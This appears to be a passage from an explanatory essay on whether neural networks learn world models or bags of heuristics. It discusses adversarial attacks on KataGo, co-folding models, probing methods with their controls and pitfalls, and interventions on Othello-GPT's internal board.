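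Many modern generators add attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For one such network, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only reproduces whole training pictures. The network often seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic that the theory predicted. The theory therefore only partly explains such systems, and its close predictions are for small networks trained on simple pictures.

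The result weakens the argument from unseen cases. The formula needs the complete training set, about 150 megabytes for the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR10, so it is no more compact than its data, yet it makes pictures that are far from any in that set. The trained networks do not necessarily store patches this way, but a novel picture is clearly not enough to show that a system has extracted a compact rule. Two such formulas with large, separate sets of face photographs would also use many of the same small patches, which may partly explain why Kadkhodaie and colleagues' pairs of networks generated nearly identical faces.

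### Surrounded groups in Go

A shortcut that works on ordinary cases can go unnoticed until someone looks for exceptions. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo under the normal rules.

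The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring itself. KataGo fails to rescue the ring before the adversary captures it, which usually decides the game. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million.

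A defeat alone would prove little, because no program plays Go perfectly. But this adversary beats KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness, and it loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. Human experts have learned to exploit the same weakness and have beaten several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's search applies the exact rules of Go, so the program has a perfect model of what each move does to the board. The weakness appears to be in how its network judges which groups are safe. KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network had learned a local rule for judging safety that doesn't extend to larger groups. For example, a rule that passes information from each stone to the next might count the same empty point again each time the information goes round a ring of stones.

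Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The retrained program resisted the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, the final adversary still won 42% of games at the same level of search.
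- They trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at the same level of search.

The transformer's failure suggests that convolution is not to blame. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process instead, because a program that plays only against itself may seldom meet the positions that would expose its mistake. The repairs did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program examined 4,096.

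### Drugs without a binding site

Researchers ran a similar test in biology by changing the situation directly. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on its surface. "Co-folding" models such as AlphaFold3 predict the protein's shape together with the position of the smaller molecule, the ligand. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives AlphaFold3's success rate on a standard benchmark as 80.5%, or 93.2% when the pocket is specified. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand is within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position.

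Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether co-folding models' predictions depend on the forces that hold a ligand in place. In CDK2, a protein that binds the molecule ATP, they altered every amino acid in contact with the ATP. In one version they substituted glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that had held the ATP. All four models still placed it in the binding pocket in much the same way. In another version they substituted phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and force the ATP out. Two models left it entirely inside, and the other two moved it but kept it close. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

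The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so memorisation could explain this result. But the researchers found the same pattern with another protein and ligand, MEK1 and an inhibitor, which were not in the training data. Three of the four models placed the inhibitor correctly at first and hardly moved it after any of the changes. Across 285 complexes, more than half of AlphaFold3's correct predictions stayed the same after each kind of change. The models seem to recognise the protein from the rest of its sequence and put the ligand where ligands usually go.

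The glycine test is less decisive than the phenylalanine one because an emptied pocket still has room for a ligand and the models always have to place it somewhere. Masters and colleagues also inferred the right outcomes from chemistry instead of measuring the altered proteins in a laboratory. The models did respond when the researchers made a sugar molecule progressively bulkier and less able to form bonds with its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first change, and AlphaFold3 moved it gradually. Their predictions reflect some chemistry, but the protein's identity often influences them more.

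### When many rules amount to a model

Someone might object that there is no real difference between heuristics and models. Any calculation looks like a set of narrow steps if examined closely enough. Each entry in the table for column addition covers just one pair of digits, but nobody concludes that column addition is just a collection of heuristics. (Researchers have made a similar claim about heuristics in networks trained on Othello.) If a system has enough rules to be right in every case, it's hard to see what a model would add.

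The objection is right that narrow parts don't prove the absence of a model. The program with two tables for 36 + 59 is made of narrow rules, and it never gets a two-digit sum wrong. But the parts can be organised in different ways, and researchers can test the consequences of those differences. Organisation also matters in the definitions quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, which describe a world model as something abstract or compressed that captures causes, as opposed to a large set of statistical associations.

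A first check is whether the rules share a state, meaning a common record of the situation that their outputs depend on. In the program with two tables, the lower limit and the last digit together fix the total, so its answers to "is it even?" and "is it over 90?" can't contradict each other. The image formula produces a third leg because it has no record of how many legs the trousers already have. The overlapping atoms similarly suggest that the ligand's position and the pocket's shape do not come from one consistent arrangement. In language-model arithmetic, the best candidate for a shared state is the total's position on the helix.

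Another criterion is transfer to new questions. Mitchell, following Andreas, recommends specifying which questions a model can help answer and how much work its user must do to get the answers. For instance, a list of chess moves determines the position, but the user still has to work it out.

Claude reuses parts of its arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose publication year, 1995, is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence of shared parts, but weaker evidence of transfer to a new kind of question, because Claude's training text probably contained many such citations. Sharing was limited in other models. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation in Llama3-8B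 were unique to that operation. In GPT-J, the helix captured less of what mattered for multiplying by 1.5 or solving $x - a = 0$ than a general-purpose summary of the activations did.

A third criterion is total description length, which matters most when the domain grows. For numbers up to 99, the two tables take about 2,450 bits, compared with about 76,000 for a full table of sums. Column addition is only somewhat shorter, with 200 entries that take about 860 bits, plus a short procedure. But for numbers up to 999, the table of blocks needs 40,000 entries and about 350,000 bits, while column addition needs no new entries. The program with two tables can reasonably be called a model of addition for numbers up to 99, but hardly a model of addition in general, because it needs new entries for every new range.

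Nobody can yet count the parts of KataGo's judgement in this way, but attempts to repair it suggest a similar pattern. Training protected it well against rings like those it had trained on, but new adversaries won with rings of a different size or with different stones inside. To a human player these variations are minor, and the same defence works against all of them.

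## Reading internal models with probes

To test whether a network's rules share a state, researchers usually start by fitting a probe to its activations. Some of the evidence in earlier sections, such as the taxi's position in the Manhattan networks, came from probes. Probe results are easy to misread because a high score can come from the network, the data or the probe itself.

### Building a probe

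The researcher picks a quantity, such as a city's latitude, the contents of a square on an Othello board or the gravitational force on a planet. She runs the network on many inputs for which she knows the answer and records the activations at one layer. Using some of these inputs, she fits a linear function that predicts the quantity from the activations, and then she tests it on the rest. The network itself doesn't change. If the activations form the rows of a matrix $A$ and the known answers form $Y$, a common method called ridge regression chooses the weights

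$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second is a weight-decay penalty of strength $\lambda$.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (2, 1) for Turin, at 45° north, and (1, 3) for Kyoto, at 35° north. With no penalty, the weights have to satisfy

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 45, \qquad w_1 + 3w_2 = 35,$$

so $w_1 = 20$ and $w_2 = 5$. If the activations for Prague are (2, 2), the probe predicts 50°, which is right.

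Only the result for Prague counts as evidence here. A probe with two weights can fit any two labels, so it would have fitted Turin and Kyoto just as well if their labels had been random numbers. Real probes can do the same with many more examples. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations, and a linear probe trained on fewer examples than that can normally fit any labels.

For quantities such as latitude, researchers usually report $R^2$ on the held-out cases. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

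### What a good score leaves open

A probe's good score on held-out cases shows that a simple function can extract the quantity from the activations. It doesn't show that the network computed the quantity, because the input may already have contained it in an equally readable form, or that the network uses it, because later layers may not use it. The probe may also have learned to compute the quantity itself. For example, if the activations merely preserve the most recent input word, a powerful probe can learn from its training labels which words are nouns.

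These worries need different checks. To find out whether the network computed the quantity, researchers can fit the same kind of probe to the raw inputs and to an untrained network of the same design. Li and colleagues use the first comparison as their condition for a "learned" model. In an example of the second, the probe for the taxi's position did far better on the network trained on random walks than on an untrained one. To find out whether the network uses the quantity, researchers have to change its activations, as they have done with Othello networks. To measure the probe's own contribution, they can give it a task on which the network can't help.

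### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed such a task for ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar is useless for predicting these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

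$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so we learn less about ELMo from its accuracy on the real tags, even though that accuracy is slightly higher. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6% and accuracy on the real ones hardly changed.

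Selectivity also shows a larger difference than accuracy does between ELMo and a version that kept its trained word representations but had untrained layers above them. A linear probe on the untrained layers got 96.3% of the real tags right, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained one. Word identities were easier to read from the untrained layers, so the probe there could rely on them more. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that training taught ELMo's second layer nothing about parts of speech.

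Low selectivity does not prove, however, that a probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective of those compared by this measure, though other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the faulty assumption that activations can't contain the information needed to solve a random task. A word's identity is enough to solve it, and preserving that identity is useful to a language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but it has the same tag everywhere in the control task, so the best solution there is to memorise each word's tag.

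A control is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from step-by-step reasoning will lead a model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The average gain was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

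### Counting the bits a probe needs

Accuracy also ignores how much a probe had to learn to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score probes by code length instead, which brings back the sender from the discussion of compression. She and her colleague both have the activations, but only she has the labels. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on these labels and use its predictions to code the next batch more cheaply. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way with batches that roughly double in size. If the first batch contains $m$ labels and the later batches are $B_2, B_3, \dots$, the total is

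$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j \ge 2}\; \sum_{c \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(c)},$$

where $q_j(c)$ is the probability that the probe, trained on all the batches before $B_j$, gives to the correct label of case $c$. If the activations have a clear pattern, the probe finds it from a few examples and the later labels cost little. If the probe has to memorise the labels word by word, every unfamiliar word is expensive.

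For ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones 515. (Without any learning, either set would take about 5,100.) The accuracies were much closer, at 97.5% and 91.9%. For the word representations below that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but they took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Voita and Titov repeated this last comparison with ten different probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags took less code in all ten.

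They also replaced all the weights above the word representations with random ones. Encoding the tags took 462 kilobits with the word representations alone, 294 with the random layers and 192 with ELMo's trained first layer. The random layers therefore provided more than half of the saving, just by mixing in information from neighbouring words. A researcher who probed only the trained network would attribute the whole saving to training.

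### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for facts about the world rather than facts about language such as part-of-speech tags. They ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Linear probes then used these activations to predict latitude and longitude for places, year of death for historical figures, and release or publication date for works.

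If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still draw a respectable world map by assigning each country the coordinates of its centre, although the model would have no information about where the countries lie. The researchers therefore trained more probes, each time leaving out one whole block of data, such as a country or a century. The errors in the table below are the share of items whose predicted positions are closer to an item's true position than that item's own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5.

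| Data (Llama-2-70B) | $R^2$ | Block left out | Error with block in training | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
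| News headlines | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes did much better than chance on unfamiliar countries, so the activations contain more than a separate label for each country. But the error more than doubled, and for New York's boroughs it was close to that of guessing. Accuracy fell less for dates, though this was probably an easier test, because most missing centuries lie between two that were in the training data.

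Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the probes tended to put a country left out of their training data in the right direction but not in the right place. They suggest that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to translate them into latitude and longitude. They call this weak evidence, since the model might instead have a hierarchy of labels for regions that cross national borders. A probe could use labels such as "Mediterranean" and "tropical" to roughly place a country it had never seen.

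Other checks were more favourable. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units raised $R^2$ for world places only to 0.926, so a linear probe recovers nearly as much as the larger one. When the researchers left out a whole type of place instead of a region, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the model represents location similarly for different types of place. They also found single neurons that track place or date, and changing one of them altered the decade that a smaller model predicted for a song, film or book. Still, they describe such representations as "basic ingredients" of a world model.

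### Geography in word counts

Li and colleagues objected to Gurnee and Tegmark's result on the grounds that a record of which words occur together might contain a rough map and timeline before any large network processes it. Places near each other tend to share a language, a climate and a history, so writers use similar words about them. People who lived at the same time also appear alongside similar words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this objection on the same data.

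Barenholtz used static word vectors, lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to appear near. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and he represented a name by the average of its words' vectors. He then fitted the same kind of linear probe to the 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Depending on the vectors, $R^2$ was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. For the Llama-2 models, Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for figures.

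Averaging is a crude way to represent a name, since it gives Paris in France and Paris in Texas the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried giving each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. Among the 89% of places and 63% of figures that had such vectors, these did as well as Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death.

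He also found that most of the language models' advantage over the averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, none of the representations ordered the items well. A good map should order them better, whereas a probe that put every place at the centre of its country would produce this pattern.

The comparison is limited because the article vectors already identify the right Paris, while a language model has to work out from the name which place is meant. Barenholtz also didn't test the neurons or the transfer between types of place. The success of word vectors shows that a high probe score is not enough to establish that Llama-2 has a map, since much simpler statistics can produce similar scores, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks one.

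Why do word counts contain maps at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical answer. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Their main assumption is that for words such as the months,

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(d_{ij}),$$

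where $d_{ij}$ is the time between the two months and $C$ is some function of it. January and March then go together as strongly as June and August, once we allow for how common each word is. Word-vector methods in effect compress a table whose entries are roughly $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$. Moving every month forward by one leaves this table unchanged, and the main patterns in any table with that property are waves. The longest wave gives month $x$ the coordinates

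$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi x}{12}\right),$$

apart from a scale factor, which puts the twelve months on a circle. Shorter waves add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they lie along a rippled curve instead, and a linear probe can read off the date by combining the waves. Latitude and longitude work similarly in two dimensions.

These predictions closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. A circle of months inside a language model is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything beyond counts of word pairs. Pair counts cannot explain the circles in the modular-addition networks, however, because every number appears with every other equally often in the full addition table.

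One of Karkada and colleagues' experiments gives the optimists some support. They deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate size. This happened because many other words also vary with the time of year. "Snow", for example, appears more with some months than with others, so it links the winter months even if they never share a sentence. The seasons produce the pattern in the counts, and to this extent Sutskever is right that text is a projection of the world. But a program that only compresses counts of word pairs recovers the same structure, so recovering it takes much less than he had in mind.

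Recent work extends both lines of evidence. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves similar results for many other kinds of symmetry and uses them to explain why learned representations of musical chords form the circle of fifths. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds dates and locations in the vectors that language models produce for pieces of text, and presents them as support for Gurnee and Tegmark. But an explanation based on word counts also predicts this finding, so the finding can't settle the dispute.

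### A shape calculated in advance

Nobody can write down the process that produces ordinary text, so nobody can calculate what an ideal reader of it should represent. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences from processes they had chosen.

Their simplest illustration is a process that repeats three steps: it outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit. The hidden state is the step that comes next. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know the state but can keep a belief about it, which is a probability for each of the three steps. If the current belief is the row of probabilities $\eta$, then after token $x$ it becomes

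$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each pair of states, the probability of outputting $x$ and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a reader begins with a probability of one third for each step and sees 0, then 1. A random bit would have been followed by 0, so the reader can be certain that these were the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, and that a random bit comes next. A reader who instead sees 1, then 0, should think the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. Both readers should give the next token a 50% chance of being 0, but the token after that is certain to be 0 for the first reader and has a 75% chance of being 1 for the second. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose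 this difference.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs that a perfect reader can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the process, trained a transformer to predict the next token, and fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

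The researchers checked whether the regression alone could have produced the fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. It emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design alone. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map put all the points near the centre of the triangle. Running the same regression on the raw tokens would be a useful further check, since the last few tokens may already determine much of the belief.

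A second process, built from random bits and a logical combination of them, has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. So the network's representations preserved distinctions that mattered only for later tokens. Tokens in this process also have no pairwise correlation, so the word-count explanation for maps and months can't apply here. The evidence is a little less direct, however, because the researchers found the beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers, which also gave the regression more inputs.

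Calculating the target in advance makes this stronger evidence than most probing results. A researcher who searches a network can try many quantities and layers and report the ones that work, which may work only because they correlate with something else. Shai and colleagues derived one detailed shape from the process alone, and few other quantities would produce it. Their hypothesis could also have failed, because a network can predict perfectly without the linear geometry that they found in trained networks. They mention a transformer that another researcher built by hand, which predicts the second process perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly.

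Later researchers developed both parts of this approach. In 2025, Teoh and colleagues used belief states as a training goal and got the mixed results on Manhattan routes described earlier. Karkada and colleagues also calculated shapes in advance, but from word statistics instead of a known hidden process. Their success shows that a correct prediction is evidence only for the structure it was derived from, which in their case was a table of word pairs.

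It is also unclear how far Shai and colleagues' result extends beyond small cases. Their processes had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. For board games or ordinary language, a full belief would need more numbers than a layer has activations, so a network could hold at most a compressed version. The researchers also did not test whether their networks compute each new belief from the previous one using anything like the formula above.

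## Whether the system uses the model that a probe finds

Even a well-controlled probe can find something that the network never uses, so researchers also change the activations and observe the effect. For instance, if a network uses an internal game board to choose its moves, moving a piece on that board should change the moves it chooses. The most thorough such tests use networks trained on the board game Othello.

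### Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose C5 is black, D5 and E5 are white, and F5 is empty. Black can play F5, which turns D5 and E5 black. A list of moves therefore directly shows which squares are full, but finding the colours requires replaying the game.

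In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, each with 512 activations per move. Every move was one of 60 tokens, and the data included no explanation that the tokens stood for squares, which squares were neighbours or what the rules were. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games of the same kind, the first version's top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions and the second's in 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

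The researchers also trained a version on 20 million random games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was only 0.02%, so it can't have relied on stored sequences. Some of the test boards may have come up in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network was trained only on moves, so this could help only if it treated those orders as equivalent.

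Next, the researchers fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. With one hidden layer added, the probe's error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on an untrained network, which only scrambles the moves, so the low error wasn't just due to the probe's own ability to compute the board from them. On the championship network, its lowest error was 9.4%.

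### Editing the board

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They ran the network on part of a game and then adjusted its activations for the latest move until the probe reported the new board. Each adjustment had the form

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $p(x)$ for the probe's reading of them, $B'$ for the target board, $\mathcal{L}$ for the difference between the reading and the target, and $\alpha$ for the size of the step. This is how an optimiser trains a network, except that it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. A single edit was not enough, because the next layer could restore the old colour using information that the edit had not touched. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

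In the example above, changing C5 from black to white should make F5 illegal for black, unless F5 also traps discs along another line. The researchers scored each edit by comparing the legal moves on the edited board with an equal number of the network's top choices. They counted both the illegal moves among those choices and the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong choice added two to the score. The average score over 1,000 cases was 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 cases. The network's original predictions scored 2.68 against the edited boards.

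Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The average was even lower, 0.06 compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game could have contained these boards, so the network can't have stored their legal moves. This is better evidence for an internal model than success on new games, because it shows that the predictions depend on the represented squares even in combinations that never occur in play.

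However, the edits test only some kinds of novelty. Each edited board differed from a real one by a single square, so most lines looked normal. A network that checked each line separately would pass this test as easily as one that had learned the rules more generally.

### Mine and yours

The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled the discs "mine" or "yours", depending on whether they belonged to the current player. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white.

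The difference arises because a linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them. Suppose a disc counts as 1 if it is the current player's and −1 if it is the opponent's, and the current player counts as 1 if black and −1 if white. The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, 1 for black and −1 for white, so a linear probe can't recover it from a network that represents only these two facts. The score of 75% fits this explanation. Averaged over a game, a little under half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colours of the others would get about three quarters right.

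The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a list of numbers to the activations at each layer, using the same list for that square in every game. The average error was 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

They also worked out part of how the network builds its board. Its first attention layer records which squares are full, and some of its attention heads (the units that gather information from earlier moves) use only every second move, which means the moves of one player. Another set of directions in the activations marks the discs that the latest move flipped. When the researchers removed this mark from a flipped disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those for a board on which the disc had not flipped. The average error was 0.486 with the edit and 1.686 without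 it.

This board meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned model, since no linear function of the move list gives the colours, and of a causal one, since editing it changes the moves. It could also have been causally complete, because the legal moves depend only on which squares are mine, yours or empty. But Nanda and colleagues found signs of a second method. They compared the first layer at which the whole board was readable with the first layer at which the network's top choices were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and more often towards the end. This still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal.

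The network still used its internal board late in the game. Edits to the board in the second half of the game worked, with an average error of 0.112 compared with 1.988 without them. A few simple rules might also be enough to find legal moves at that stage, because few squares are empty and many of those are legal. The network may run both methods side by side, or simple rules may produce a first answer that later layers correct using the board.

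Not every pattern researchers have found in Othello networks has passed such a test. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features predicted whether a disc was stable, meaning that it could not flip again for the rest of the game. Stable discs matter a great deal for winning, but this network was trained on random moves, so tracking them would not obviously help it predict the next move. The features also varied between runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that these features may respond to simpler things, such as edges and corners. The evidence is correlational, so it can't show whether stability affects the network's predictions.

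### Narrow rules that read a board

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) examines the same kind of network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from that study. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. This rule is only a guess, because the disc on A4 may have trapped discs along a different line. Lin and colleagues also found neurons in later layers that detect the patterns that make particular moves legal.

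Singh and colleagues looked for such neurons automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions such as "is D2 the opponent's?". The trees worked well ($R^2$ above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When the researchers replaced the well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6.

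In a more precise test, the researchers switched off the neurons that responded to a single pattern that makes a square legal, such as a line along a certain diagonal. They compared positions where the square was legal through that pattern with positions where it was legal because of a different line. For the 48 squares outside the central block of 16, the move's probability fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The neurons therefore contribute to recognising the patterns they appear to detect. But in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must also have other ways of recognising that the move is legal.

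These rules and the board could both be part of the explanation for the network's success, because the exact rule for legal moves is itself a list of narrow patterns. An empty square is legal if, in at least one direction, it is followed by an unbroken run of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. There are exactly 960 such patterns, counting every possible square, direction and length of run (leaving out the four central squares, which are never empty). A program that checked all 960 against the current board would be a bag of narrow rules, and it would always identify the legal moves correctly.

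Most of the evidence fits an account in which the early layers build the board state, partly with rough rules like the one for A4, and layers 5 and 6 use it to detect patterns. The rules share this state, which was the first criterion for distinguishing a model from a collection of heuristics. An edit to one square can therefore change the network's output for every move that depends on that square.

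The network may have an accurate model of the state and still represent the law as a long list of cases instead of in a compact form. A person can learn the idea of trapping discs once and apply it to any line on a board of any size. A network with separate neurons for separate patterns would need new neurons for a larger board, just as the program with two tables needed new entries for larger numbers.

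### What different training produces

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on random games. The network trained on championship games did much worse on the tests of Vafa and colleagues, which check whether a system treats different histories alike when they lead to the same state. As Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount in *From States to Dynamics*, it would predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after a different opening that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

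Cao and colleagues take this to mean that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and a probe can read the board from it almost perfectly, even though the network probably relies on memorised statistics. The championship network is a weak example, because in the original study 5.17% of its moves were illegal and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares.

It is also unclear why the two networks differ. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games cover fewer kinds of position, but the random set was also about 180 times as large. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) suggests that size matters a great deal. When GPT-2 was trained from scratch on 200,000 random games, 13.6% of its moves were illegal. The figure was still 10.4% with 2 million games, and it fell below 0.1% only with the full set. Separating the two explanations would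 require training networks on equal numbers of random and championship games and then applying Vafa and colleagues' tests.

Li and colleagues had earlier edited each square in turn in both networks and measured how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal, while in the championship network distant squares mattered too. The researchers attributed this to strategy, since an expert's choice depends on the whole board. That is plausible, but a network with a less accurate model of the board might also respond to squares that have nothing to do with the move.

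Yuan and Søgaard extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello when they had fewer games to learn from. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. It would have stayed below 0.2% if the second move had been as reliable as the first, and a network that correctly updated its representation of the board after its own move should have come much closer to that figure.

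They also tested whether the models had learned similar representations, by looking for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They report up to 99% accuracy even when the procedure had no matching pairs of positions to learn from, and consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. But they compared the models' last layers, which are only one step away from the predicted moves. Models that predict the same legal moves should have similar activations there whether or not they represent the board, so agreement in the middle layers would be more informative.

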